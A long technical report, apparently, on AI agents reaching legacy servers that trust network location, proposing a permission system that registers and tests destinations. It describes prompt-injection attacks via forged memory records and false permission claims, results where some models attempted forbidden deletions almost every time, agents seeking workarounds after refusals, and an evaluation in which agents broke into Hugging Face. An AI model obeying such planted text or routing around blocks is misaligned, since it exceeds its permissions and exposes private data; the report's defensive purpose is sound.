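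AWS described the new checks as extra layers and estimated, from its own analysis of real flaws, that they stop the "vast majority" of SSRF vulnerabilities. The announcement includes no figures for that analysis. AWS recommends combining the new version with two older precautions: limiting the permissions of the server's role and using firewall rules on the machine to restrict access to the service. Both can still help when the caller is an agent.

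At launch, AWS left both versions on by default because many customers had tools that depended on the first. It gave customers a count of first-version requests on each server so they could see when it was safe to switch that version off. It also labelled credentials with the version that had issued them, so customers could set a storage bucket to reject credentials from the first version.

InfoQ (2023), a software news site, reported four years later that new types of AWS server would support only the second version by default, though customers could still enable the first. BeyondMachines' *Hacking campaign targets Amazon EC2 instance metadata via SSRF* describes a campaign between 13 and 25 March 2025 in which attackers looked for websites with SSRF flaws on Amazon's rented servers and used those flaws to request credentials from the first version. Amazon had a second version ready, controlled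 the service and could measure who still used the first, advantages that the owner of an old payroll server doesn't have. Even so, attackers were still targeting the first version more than five years after the second was released.

### Agent tools that trusted local connections

Like the original metadata service, some agent software has treated any request from the same machine as legitimate. The best-documented example is MCP Inspector, a tool for testing and debugging MCP servers, which are programs that let agents use other systems. The developer operates the tool's client in a web browser, and its proxy starts MCP servers and exchanges messages with them.

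Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate the client, so it would start programs for anything that could send it a request. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, classifies the cause as missing authentication for a critical function and the result as remote code execution, which means an outsider could run programs on the developer's computer. GitHub rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, or "critical". NIST, which maintains the database, had not added its own rating.

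OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists versions back to 0.0.1 as affected. The tool had apparently lacked the check since its first release.

An outsider could reach this local tool through the developer's web browser. According to *MCP Inspector*, a copy of the tool's documentation, a developer who ran the proxy without authentication could lose control of the computer by visiting a malicious website or viewing a malicious advertisement. The browser was already a program inside the boundary that took instructions from people outside it, because it runs code that strangers wrote. When that code contacts a local service, the request comes from the developer's own machine.

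The fix was to require a token. According to GitHub's *MCP Inspector*, the proxy now generates a random session token when it starts and prints it in the text window where the developer launched the tool. A malicious web page cannot read that window, so it has no valid token to send. Developers can still turn the check off, but only with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

Inspector's token is better protected than the metadata service's token, which the service gives to any local program that requests it. Inspector's token travels by a separate route that a web page can't access. But it shows only that the caller has obtained the token. An agent that could read the developer's console could obtain it too, and the proxy would treat the agent as the developer.

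A similar flaw appeared in 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55837*, a helper program for dbt Platform, a service for managing data projects, gave the user's access tokens to any process that could reach it on the local machine. A program already on the computer could request them directly. An outsider could get them through the user's browser with DNS rebinding, in which a website makes its name point to the user's machine so that the browser treats the local service as part of the site. The tokens gave access to the victim's projects, jobs and stored secrets. Version 1.20.0 fixed the flaw.

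The helper's design closely resembled the first version of Amazon's metadata service. Both were local services that gave credentials to anything that could reach them. Seven years after the Capital One breach, this mistake was still easy to make in new software. These vulnerability records show that an attack was possible, but they are not evidence that one took place.

### How common is the problem in MCP servers?

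An MCP server carries out an agent's tool calls on another system and often holds the credentials for that system. The other system can identify only the MCP server, not the agent or person behind a call. If the MCP server doesn't distinguish between its callers either, anyone who can reach it may be able to use its access. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion.

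Typically, a legitimate user authorises the server once and the server stores the result. Later, a different agent or script sends a tool call, and the server carries it out under the earlier authorisation, so the second caller doesn't need to steal a password or bypass a check.

To find out how common this is, the researchers collected 6,137 MCP server projects from two existing datasets, 2,421 of them in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. They built a program called MCPAuthChecker, which examines each project in three stages:

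1. It finds the points in the code where an incoming tool call begins to run.
2. It traces the paths from those points to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks along each path for a check that applies to that particular call.
3. If the code contains a check but it is unclear whether the check covers every call, the program runs the server, makes a call and observes whether it succeeds.

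The researchers classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. In 1,279 of these, they found tools with no authorisation check. In 242, a tool checked authorisation once and reused the result. In 1,639, a tool made some check while running but applied it inconsistently or relied on information left in memory from earlier calls. These figures add up to more than 2,846, presumably because one server can have more than one of these problems.

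The 1,279 servers with unchecked tools come closest to location-based trust. If one of them is on a network, any caller that can reach it can use those tools. The other two patterns are related, but in those the server required authorisation at some point and then failed to tie it to one caller.

Popular projects did no better. Among servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, only about 35% passed.

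The headline figure of 46.4% may be too low. The breakdown lists 2,846 servers as insecure and 2,554 as secure, a total of 5,400, and omits the other 737. If the program reached no result for those 737, about 53% of the servers it could assess were insecure.

The program also makes mistakes. In tests on a random sample of 100 projects, its recall for authorisation was about 92% in Python and 90% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates below 5%. Errors of this size could change the total by several percentage points, but the problem would still be common.

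A larger uncertainty is how people use these servers. Huang and colleagues analysed public code and ran tests on their own computers, but did not measure deployed systems. Many MCP servers run as local processes that exchange messages directly with the program that started them. If that program is the only possible caller, a missing check does little harm until someone makes the server available over a network. The study doesn't show how many organisations have done so.

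Huang and colleagues applied a stricter test in a separate study and found a much lower rate. Of 87 open-source MCP projects with more than 1,000 stars each, eight (about 9%) had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Other people had already reported two of these, and a third project had fixed the flaw in its latest release. The researchers were still reporting the other five, though one developer had confirmed the problem and later fixed it. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many servers with weak authorisation do not expose their owners to a complete takeover.

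Some of the examples still gave callers a lot of power. One server inserted a caller's text into a Git command, so an attacker could write text that ran other commands. Others let any caller move the mouse, type on the keyboard and take screenshots. A third group logged in to Slack or AWS once, with powerful credentials, and used that login for every caller. Slack or AWS would receive valid credentials and could not tell the intended caller from an intruder.

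The researchers attribute these flaws to the developers of individual servers, not to the MCP specification. The payroll company might connect its agent to the payroll server through an MCP server at 10.20.6.30 that accepts calls from every machine in the building. A warehouse computer that the firewall blocks from the payroll server could then send a tool call to the MCP server and receive a salary figure in return. The payroll server would accept the request because it comes from a permitted address. No model takes part in the exchange, so it doesn't matter how reliably the agent's model refuses improper requests.

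### How direct is the evidence about agents?

None of these cases is a confirmed breach of a legacy system through an AI agent. The intermediary in the Capital One breach was a firewall, and the findings about MCP software concern flaws in code.

Agents have carried out at least one serious break-in at another organisation. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The break-in does not by itself show that location-based trust was a cause.

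The evidence is strongest for the trusting system's part in the mechanism. Capital One's loss happened because a service answered a request based on the machine it came from, without any information about the outsider behind it. The payroll server is in the same position, so the case's age does little to weaken the comparison.

Evidence of the agent's role comes mostly from experiments, such as the sandbox trials that Mellafe Zuvic reported. These experiments don't show how often anyone obtains real data this way.

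Connecting the two parts requires a small inference. If an agent can reach the payroll server and its model sends the request, the server will respond. The evidence does not support an estimate of how often this happens, because Capital One is a single case, chosen for its size, and the MCP study counted projects, not incidents.

A lack of publicly confirmed cases would also be weak evidence of the true number. Thompson allegedly copied data on about 100 million people to a server at her home, which gave investigators something to find. But if a warehouse supervisor asks an agent what a colleague earns, there may be no reason for anyone to investigate.

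## Why is it not enough to tell the agent to stay out?

The payroll company could add a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it not to contact the payroll server. This takes almost no effort and would probably prevent most improper requests. But an instruction only influences what the model writes, and the harness will still carry out a forbidden call if the model produces one.

### Six places to stop a request

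The company could try to stop the supervisor's request at six points:

| Where | What it can act on | Can it keep the agent out of payroll? |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing directly; it is text that the model reads | Only if the model follows it |
| Model's judgement | The conversation, including any forged text | Only if the model refuses every time |
| Harness's tool policy | The tool and the values in the call | Yes, for calls that pass through it |
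| Issuer of credentials | Requests for credentials | No, because the server requires none |
| Network path | Source and destination addresses | Yes, for the agent's whole machine |
| Payroll server | The source address | Only by refusing everything from that address |

The model receives all its input as one sequence of text, so anyone who can add to that text can try to override the company's instruction. The model also has no list of the 40 finance staff and no proof of who is asking, so it can't judge well whether to allow a request.

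The harness's tool policy determines which calls the harness will carry out. The harness applies it after the model has written a call, so a rule against 10.20.8.15 works whatever led the model to write that address. The toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined have no such rule by default, so the company would have to add one. Even then, the rule only covers calls whose destination the harness can determine. If the agent has a tool that runs commands, a call may contain only the name of a script, with the payroll server's address inside the script.

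A firewall rule that drops traffic from the agent's machine (10.20.6.30) to the payroll server (10.20.8.15) blocks both scripts and tool calls. It also cuts off any other program on the agent's machine that needs payroll. The rule doesn't help if the agent can pass its request through another machine that the payroll server accepts. And if a legacy system runs on the same machine as the agent, traffic between them never reaches the company's firewall, so the company has to block it on the machine itself.

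The payroll server might have a setting that blocks the agent's address. Much like the firewall rule, this would shut out both the supervisor and the finance staff who use the agent.

### Why withholding a credential fails

The usual way to keep a program out of a system is not to give it a credential. Suppose the company also has a newer expenses system that requires a token from a sign-on service. If the company configures the sign-on service not to issue a token to the agent, the agent can still send requests to the expenses system, but the system will reject them.

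The payroll server makes no such check, so withholding a token from the agent changes nothing there.

During a security review, an administrator who lists the agent's credentials will find none for payroll and may conclude that the agent has no access to it. To find the access, the administrator has to check which machines the agent can reach from its own.

A token can still help if another component requires it. The harness could refuse to contact payroll unless the agent has a token for that purpose. The harness would then be enforcing the rule, so a script that contacted the server directly would still need no token.

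### How well do instructions and judgement hold?

In *Recognition Without Enforcement*, Leong (2026) tested self-arbitration, in which a model decides for itself which of several conflicting instructions to follow. In the basic setup, an agent manages files and has a tool that deletes all of them. Its memory contains a forged record that leads towards a deletion, and Leong counted how often the model called the tool. Leong published the study in August 2026 and later revised it, correcting several figures and withdrawing some claims.

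In one of the tests, which closely resembles an order to stay out, the standing instructions gave the agent read-only access and a user asked for a deletion anyway. Leong ran three models 50 times under each of four conditions that differed only in the memory record. No model called the deletion tool in the 450 trials where the record was absent, forbade deletion, or gave a practical reason for it. When the record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini called the tool in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none.

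The instruction worked against a direct request and a plausible excuse, but on one model it failed completely against a false claim of permission. A supplier could make a similar claim to the payroll agent by writing in an email that finance had approved access for this task.

In a larger test, Leong explicitly banned deletion and tried 50 forged records, written by another model, 10 times each on 15 models. The models called the tool in 132 of 7,500 trials, or 1.76%. GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of those calls, and 12 of the 15 models made none. The layout of the messages also raised the rate for some models and lowered it for others, so 1.76% is not a general failure rate.

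Even a low failure rate matters when many people can keep trying. If a model gives way to 1% of improper requests and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 requests succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Outcomes in Leong's test were not independent, because the successful attempts clustered on particular wordings. Twelve of the 50 records worked on GPT-4.1-mini at least half the time. Many people would therefore fail however often they repeated the same wording, but anyone who found an effective one could reuse it.

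The company could also tell the model to check suspicious text before acting on it. Leong tested this instruction on ten models, without also banning deletion. It cut deletions to zero on five of them, including GPT-5.5, which had deleted in all 150 trials without the instruction. Two Claude models never deleted with or without it, and GPT-4.1-mini deleted in all 150 trials both with and without it.

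In a separate run with different records, GPT-4.1-mini made the deletion in 6 of 150 trials when given one instruction to check the record. When given a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, it made the deletion in all 150 trials. A company could therefore weaken its instructions by rewording them, without noticing.

The wording of the attack also matters. GPT-5.5 never carried out the deletion when a record had labels such as SYSTEM-ROOT and OVERRIDE, but it did so in 84% of trials when the record contained a calmly worded request to clear temporary files. The model had apparently learned to resist text that looks like an attack, but that does little to stop a request that looks ordinary, as the supervisor's question about a colleague's pay would.

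Results can also change while the model's name stays the same. Under one combination of instructions and attack, GPT-4.1 called the tool in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another. A test before deployment may not show how the company's model will behave a month later.

### What happened with enforcement outside the model

Leong then tested two defences that don't depend on the model's decision:

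- **A check on memory records.** Each legitimate record carries a code computed from its contents and a secret key. Software outside the model checks the code and discards any record that fails before the model can read it.
- **A gate on tool calls.** The software that carries out tool calls refuses a high-risk call unless there is a valid token for it.

To test the gate, Leong left the forged record in the model's input and ran between 316 and 450 trials for each combination of test conditions. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, and GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it every time. The gate rejected every unauthorised attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted the deletion, so its trials provide no evidence about the gate.

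The main experiment combined both defences. It tested four models against three attack channels, which are routes for delivering a forged instruction to the model. Each combination of model and channel was tested 150 times, and none of the 1,800 trials led to an unauthorised deletion. In 600 separate trials where the agent had a valid token for a legitimate deletion, the call went through 599 times.

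The zeros follow largely from the design, as Leong acknowledges for the gate. The gate rejects any high-risk call without a valid token, so if it is coded correctly, it will reject every such call, however many trials are run. The trials show that the code worked as intended on calls from real models and didn't block legitimate work. They don't measure how hard it would be to get around the gate.

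That makes the attempt rates from the gate test more informative than the zero success rates. Three of the models tried to delete the files almost every time, and the gate stopped them. A company that relied on those models' judgement would have had almost no protection against this attack.

### What a simulated backend leaves untested

The deletions in the main experiment ran against a simulated backend rather than a real file system. A test like this can show whether the gate approved or refused a call, but not whether a real system would then have behaved as expected.

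Leong later ran 1,350 trials with three models on a real directory tree. The folder that the agent could change contained a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, that pointed outside the folder. A check that only compared the text of the path would have approved a deletion through the link. The stricter check that controlled the tool first followed the link to its target, and none of the 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted area succeeded.

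The payroll company could make a similar mistake. A harness rule that looks for the text "10.20.8.15" would miss a request to a machine name that leads to the same address. It could also miss a request to a permitted page that redirects the agent to the payroll server.

The agent did slightly worse on legitimate work in this run, making at least one permitted deletion in 120 of 150 legitimate trials. The count rose to 144 in a repeat run where the models could write longer outputs, so the gate was probably not the main cause of the shortfall.

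The run also showed that a gate does not stop unwanted actions that the agent's token allows. In 42 trials, the agent already had a valid token, and a properly signed record led it towards a deletion that the token allowed. It carried out the deletion in 31. The gate let these deletions through because it checked what the agent was allowed to do, not whether the user wanted it done. If the company gave its staff agent a token for payroll, the supervisor's question would pass the gate in the same way. The rule for such systems therefore has to deny the agent access altogether.

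Leong did not test attackers who steal the secret key or a token, or what happens if a file changes between the gate's check and the deletion. More importantly for the payroll company, none of these tests included a server that trusts network location, or an agent with a second route to its target. The gate's guarantee holds only if every high-risk call passes through it. A simulated tool can be reached in only one way, but the payroll server answers any request from a permitted address. The company should therefore block the network path as well as the tool call.

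Leong is the study's only author, and nobody has independently replicated it. But the case for enforcement outside the model holds even if the exact percentages are off, as long as models sometimes make the forbidden call.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for security managers published in August 2026, describes instructions alone as "a weak defense", even though model sellers have little reason to understate how well their models follow instructions. In the guide's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains text instructing the agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. OpenAI recommends having the repository's own rules block those changes and letting the agent propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still attempt the changes, but the harm doesn't reach the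 finished product.

OpenAI also warns that a harness does not isolate an agent by itself. Isolation depends on the environment the agent runs in and the controls around it. This supports combining a network block with the harness's tool policy, especially for an agent that can run commands.

Some of the guide's advice requires a more capable system than the payroll server. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task, with a separate authorisation check at the system the agent is trying to use. It also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment system, for example, would enforce its own spending limits. The payroll server can't do any of this, so the company has to put its controls further away, at the harness and on the network.

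Monitoring is another of OpenAI's layers, but it is a poor substitute for a block here. The company may be able to reverse a wrongly changed bank detail, but it can't take back a salary the supervisor has already seen. OpenAI likewise notes that a disclosure of sensitive data can't always be undone.

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026), which introduces the company's own guide, warns that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". The warning concerns permissions that an agent already has, so it doesn't count against using access controls to limit them. The payroll agent's network address works like a permanent permission that nobody meant to grant. Anthropic recommends limiting permissions to each task and designing on the assumption that an attacker has already got in, which means a company can't count on the model to obey its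 instructions.

According to ForkLog, a news site, the guide's basic measures include denying access by default and giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. The payroll server would ignore that identity, but the harness could use it. Sprinto, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the guide distinguishes between network paths that do not exist and paths that are merely inconvenient to use. Telling an agent to stay out of payroll does not remove the network path to the payroll server.

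*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a newsletter article by a writer on zero trust, dismisses Anthropic's guide as a commercial because the guide names no authors or sources. That is a fair reason not to treat the guide as evidence. Both companies' guides are best read as expert advice, and their shared view that permissions need limits outside the model is consistent with Leong's measurements.

### What instructions are still good for

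The company should still tell the agent to stay out of payroll. In Leong's tests, instructions often kept the agent from trying to get in, and they cost far less than changes to a network. They also provide some protection if the company has made a mistake in its tool policy or firewall rules.

Telling the agent to stay out also reduces the number of blocked calls, which makes the remaining ones easier to investigate. If the agent tries to reach the payroll system whenever someone mentions pay, the harness's log will fill with harmless refusals. If it has been told not to, a blocked call is more likely to mean that somebody has misled the agent or that its instructions have stopped working.

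Instructions also help the agent explain a refusal. A firewall typically drops a request without giving a reason, so the agent may report that the payroll server is down or try to reach it another way. With a suitable instruction, the agent can tell the supervisor that it has no access to payroll and that the finance department handles questions about pay. OpenAI recommends that an agent's operators be able to find out which control blocked a task and what would justify an exception, because unexplained failures push users towards tools with less oversight.

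In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) reports a similar problem from his work as Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. When security staff simply say no to a proposed use of agents, employees use agents anyway, without monitoring. At the payroll company, a finance officer whose request fails for no apparent reason might install a personal agent on her office computer. The payroll server already accepts that computer's address, and the rules written for 10.20.6.30 would not apply to her computer.

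## How does a permission system refuse systems that cannot identify their callers?

A firewall rule between 10.20.6.30 and the payroll server protects one server from one agent. The company would need another rule for every new agent and every old system that somebody remembers. A permission system can apply a single rule to all of them:

The permission system can grant an agent access to a destination only if the company has registered that destination and the destination authenticates each caller. It denies access to all other destinations.

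A destination is one service on one machine, identified by the machine's host name or address and the service's port number. The permission system keeps a register of destinations and a record of each agent's grants. Its policy service decides on each request, and checks in the harness and on the network enforce those decisions regardless of what the model writes.

The rule combines ideas from several proposals and products. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes that an agent can reach nothing by default and that a trusted authority must grant access to each destination, so the agent can't just claim to have permission.

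Google's tutorial *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes the closest working example, a gateway that blocks requests to any host missing from a registry. For a registered MCP server, the gateway also checks whether the requesting agent has permission to call it. But the tutorial's command for registering a server records only a name, an address and a description of the tools, with no field for how the server authenticates its callers.

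AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* lists relying on network boundaries alone as a mistake, because any agent that can reach another can then give it instructions. The guidance covers agents that call one another, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that calls a payroll server.

Taken literally, the rule would also block public websites, since most of them don't identify their readers. Reading a public page breaks no intended boundary, so the company can keep a separate list of public sites that agents may read. However, whoever writes the pages on a listed site may be able to steer the agent.

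The rule covers only agents whose traffic passes through the company's checks. To cover personal agents on office computers, the company has to either control which software runs on those computers or apply the same network checks to them.

### Four classes of destination

Whether a destination "authenticates each caller" depends on what it receives with a request:

| Class | What the destination receives | Decision |
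|---|---|---|
| Location only | A network address | Deny |
| Shared secret | A password or key that all callers use | Deny |
| Agent identity | A credential that belongs to this agent | Allow under one of two conditions |
| User and agent identity | Proof of the agent's identity and of the user's | Allow |

A shared secret proves only that the caller has it, although it looks like authentication because callers without it get nothing. Suppose the staff agent and a stock-control program use the same database password. The database can't give the agent fewer rights than the program, and no one can tell from its log which of them made a request. To cut off the agent, the company would have to change the password for both.

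The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that attackers can also steal keys that organisations share across agents, leave unchanged or protect poorly. It recommends giving every agent its own keys or certificates. According to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance jointly.

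When each agent has its own credential, the destination can limit, log and cut off that agent. But the credential doesn't identify who asked the agent to act. Surapani and colleagues found the same gap in the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds.

An agent-identity destination is therefore acceptable in either of two cases. In the first, both boundary conditions hold: everyone who can steer the agent, and everyone who can see its output, is allowed to do whatever the agent's account can do. The company can sometimes meet these conditions by narrowing the account's permissions. Suppose a staff-records system gives the agent an account that can read only office phone numbers, which all 3,000 employees are allowed to see. An agent open to all employees then meets both conditions if it reads no text from outside the company and sends nothing outside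 it. It would not meet them if the account could also read home addresses.

The other condition is that the permission system checks each user's rights before it forwards a request. It must get the user's identity from the signed-in session, because a name in the model's output doesn't prove who the user is. It also needs a current record of what that user may do at the destination. If the answer will go to a shared channel, the system must check the rights of the channel's readers too. The grants in Google's tutorial depend on the agent and the tool, not on the user, so a company using that design would have to add this check.

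A destination that receives both identities can apply the user's rights itself, and its log can record the person and the agent together.

### A two-part test

An owner may mistakenly believe that an old system checks its callers, so the company should test a destination before registering it. The owner has to consent, because the test sends requests to a working system and some old equipment may react badly to unexpected ones. The tester sends the requests from the agent's machine, or from another machine that the destination would treat the same way.

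1. The tester sends a harmless request without credentials, such as a request to read the record of a fictitious employee. It must fail.
2. Two test users with different rights make the same request through the agent. They must get different answers.

In the first part of the test, the request needs to come from inside the trusted range. If the tester used a laptop outside that range, the payroll server or its firewall would refuse the request because of the laptop's address, and the server would seem to authenticate its callers. When the request comes from 10.20.6.30, the server returns the record and fails the test.

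A refused request can also be misleading, because the server may be down or the agent's own network rules may have blocked the request before it arrived. The tester therefore opens a temporary path and confirms that the same request succeeds with a valid credential. The tester also reads the reply, because some sites return a sign-in page with the status code for success, and a badly built site may send the protected page along with a redirect to the sign-in page.

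The second part covers the whole route from the user's session to the destination. On the expenses system, a finance test user should see the fictitious employee's claims, but a warehouse test user should not. If the agent serves only finance staff, the warehouse user should not be able to open a session. If all employees have the same rights, the second test user can be a contractor with none.

For this part, the tester should give the harness a fixed tool call instead of asking the model a question. The model might decline to answer the warehouse user, which would produce two different answers even if no program checked anyone's rights.

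Different answers also don't show which system on the route caused the difference. A database with one shared password could pass the test if the harness rejected one of the users. So the tester checks that the agent has its own credential and that the destination's log uses that credential to identify the agent.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used a related kind of test while measuring how coding agents perform under security restrictions. Before each run, their software confirmed that forbidden operations failed and permitted ones still worked. It also tried ways around the restrictions, such as connecting to a raw address or starting a second program. If a required test failed, they discarded the attempt and started again in a fresh environment. A company needs both kinds of test, because theirs examined the restrictions around the agent, whereas the two-part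 test examines the destination and the route to it.

A pass covers only the operations the tester tried. Huang and colleagues found many MCP servers that checked authorisation inconsistently, so the test should include every kind of operation the agent will use.

### The decision

The rule fits in a few lines, where the first line that applies settles the matter:

```
decide(agent, user, destination, operation):
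    entry = register.lookup(destination)

    if the lookup failed, or entry is missing or expired:   DENY
    if entry.class is LOCATION_ONLY or SHARED_SECRET:       DENY
    if agent has no grant for this entry and operation:     DENY

    if entry.class is USER_AND_AGENT and user is verified:  ALLOW

    if entry.class is AGENT_IDENTITY:
        if both boundary conditions hold:                   ALLOW
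        if user is verified and may do this operation:      ALLOW

    DENY
```

The policy service checks the class before it looks for a grant, so an administrator can't open the payroll server to an agent by adding a grant. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for harnesses, Joshi (2026) also recommends deciding refusals first and letting no later step turn a refusal into permission. Joshi found that his own harness did not always decide refusals first, so a company should test the order in its own system.

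A scheduled job has no signed-in user to verify, so the code denies it access to destinations that expect a user's identity. It can use an agent-identity destination if both boundary conditions hold. The final line catches any class that the code doesn't recognise.

Suppose the payroll company has a staff agent, open to all employees, and a finance agent, which only the 40 finance staff can steer or read. Neither agent's permission system checks users' rights. The company considers five destinations:

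| Destination | Request without credentials | Two test users | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll server | Returns the record | Not needed | Location only | Deny both agents |
| Stock database with one password for all programs | Fails | Same answer | Shared secret | Deny both agents |
| Supplier ledger with an account for each agent | Fails | Same answer through the staff agent; the finance agent turns the warehouse user away | Agent identity | Allow the finance agent, deny the staff agent |
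| Expenses system that receives both identities | Fails | Different answers | User and agent identity | Allow either agent, if it has a grant |
| Sales dashboard that nobody registered | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown | Deny both agents |

Access to the supplier ledger depends on the agent as well as the destination. All 40 finance staff are allowed to use the whole ledger, so the finance agent meets both boundary conditions. The staff agent could gain access if the company added a check on each user's rights. The sales dashboard might authenticate its callers properly, but it stays closed until someone tests it.

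### When the checks run

The permission system should apply the rule when an administrator requests a grant and again whenever an agent opens a connection. The first check stops the system from recording a grant for the payroll server. The second check is necessary because the destination, the agent or the user's rights may have changed since the grant. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of its components can keep using the start-up decisions to manage customers' accounts.

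Withdrawing a grant has to affect open connections too. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that controls the network access of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run. A change to a sandbox's policy is complete only after the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old policy. The proxy then checks every new request against the new policy. A permission system that checks users' rights also has to check each request separately, because one connection may carry requests for several people.

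If the policy service fails, the agent should lose access. The sample configuration in Google's tutorial instead gives the permission check one second to reply and sets failOpen to true, so that requests can continue when the check is unavailable. This may suit a demonstration, but it would let an agent past the check during an outage, which an attacker might be able to cause.

Failing closed means that an outage of the policy service stops every agent that depends on it. The company can limit the disruption by letting the proxy reuse recent decisions for a few minutes. A withdrawn grant may then remain in effect for that time, so the period should be short. The proxy should reuse decisions only for destinations it has already checked.

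### Names, redirects and command-line tools

A request usually contains a name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into an address. If the permission system approves the name and another program looks up the address later, whoever controls the name's DNS record can change the address in between. The proxy should look up the address, check it and connect to that same address. Davidovich and colleagues had their software recheck addresses this way so that an approved name couldn't lead to a private network. A company that registers internal systems can't block all private addresses, so it has to record which addresses each internal name may lead to.

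*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends that rules for services outside the company use names instead of addresses, because the addresses change. The network component described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines the destination, the protocol, the DNS information and, where needed, the identity in the server's certificate.

A redirect is a reply that tells the caller to request a different address. If the expenses system redirected the agent to 10.20.8.15, the permission system would have to treat the next request as a new one and deny it. The harness should also not send the expenses system's credential to the new address.

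The agent's proxy can't check requests that a registered system sends. If the expenses system had an SSRF flaw and ran on a machine whose requests the payroll server accepted, an agent could still use it to look up a salary. Whoever registers a destination should therefore ask whether it fetches addresses that its callers supply.

Command-line tools can open connections that the harness doesn't detect, so the network has to allow their traffic only one route out. In a simple setup described in a post by CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, the agent's outgoing requests pass through a proxy built with the web server NGINX. Firewall rules drop all other outgoing traffic, so a script that ignores the proxy settings can't connect.

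Davidovich and colleagues tied their firewall rule to the agent's user account. Programs that the agent started ran under the same account, so the rule covered them too. The proxy ran under a different account, so the agent could not switch it off. Their rules also blocked the cloud metadata service involved in the Capital One breach. A similar rule can keep the agent from reaching legacy services on its own machine by blocking loopback traffic from the agent's account except to the proxy.

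Some database and file-sharing programs can't use a web proxy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a component that handles packets as they leave the sandbox and forwards only those the policy allows, so it doesn't rely on each program's proxy settings.

### Sub-agents

An agent may start a sub-agent to do part of its work. The sub-agent needs its own identity and should never have more access than the agent that started it. Surapani and colleagues recommend narrowing the permissions at each handover instead of copying them. If the sub-agent runs on a different machine, that machine needs the same network restrictions.

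If an agent accepts requests, the permission system should treat it as a destination too. If the finance agent accepted instructions from any program that could reach it, it would belong to the location-only class, and no other agent could have a grant for it.

Even if the finance agent authenticates the staff agent, connecting the two would break the finance agent's boundary conditions. The permission system has to recalculate those conditions before it allows the connection. It must then either refuse the connection or withdraw the finance agent's access to the supplier ledger.

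### A useful refusal

According to Joshi, a model that receives only "denied" may retry the action or look for a workaround. He recommends that a refusal include the name of the person or rule responsible, a statement that the action did not take place and, for a firm prohibition, an instruction not to look for a way around it.

In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, a proxy answered agents' blocked requests with only the web's standard error code for "forbidden". Runs that hit a network restriction averaged 10.5 network refusals, while runs that hit a privilege restriction averaged 1.4 privilege refusals. Some of the network refusals may have come from attempts to fetch different files, and the researchers didn't test a fuller message for comparison. Joshi also leaves open whether a good explanation would stop models from trying a refused action in another form. Improving the message is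 worthwhile because it takes little effort, but the block has to work without it.

When the staff agent tries to look up a salary, the permission system could return this:

> The agent permission system blocked this request before it reached the payroll server. The request returned no data. No agent may use this server. Do not try another address, tool or agent. Tell the user that the finance department answers questions about pay. Reference: 4417.

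The message doesn't mention that the server accepts any request from the right network. That fact would help an administrator, but it would help an attacker who was steering the agent even more. The reference number lets the administrator find the reason in the log:

```
reference:    4417
time:         2026-10-07 09:42:16
agent:        staff-agent
user:         supervisor-208 (from signed-in session)
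conversation: c-90317
requested:    payroll.internal, port 80, read
address:      10.20.8.15
register:     entry 12, version 3, LOCATION_ONLY
decision:     DENY, class not permitted
enforced by:  outgoing proxy
```

The company should leave passwords, tokens and the contents of replies out of this log, or the log would become another place to steal them from.

A permission system should record all refusals in one place. In Google's design, the gateway blocks a request to an unregistered host before it reaches the service that checks an agent's permissions, so that service keeps no audit record of the attempt. An investigator who searched only that service's records would miss every such attempt. Google provides a dashboard with a separate panel for these blocks, which shows the agent and the host it requested.

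After a refusal, the agent must not be able to grant itself the missing permission. *AC4A* (2026) presents an access-control system for agents. In one of its modes, a language model works out the missing permissions and grants them, while the agent retries until it succeeds. The paper warns that this mode provides no security beyond a log of what the agent added. Joshi's rule is to store grants in a file that the model can never write to.

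Palantir's *Agent proxy runtime configuration reference* describes a similar precaution for software that connects the company's platform to a customer's network. Palantir calls this software an agent, but it isn't an AI agent. An administrator can list the addresses it may contact in a file on its machine, and the software won't run the proxy if it can modify that file. Palantir also notes that, without further controls, anyone who can assign the software to a data source needs to be trusted with every system its machine can reach. The same caution applies to anyone who can edit the register of destinations.

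### Wrong classifications and later changes

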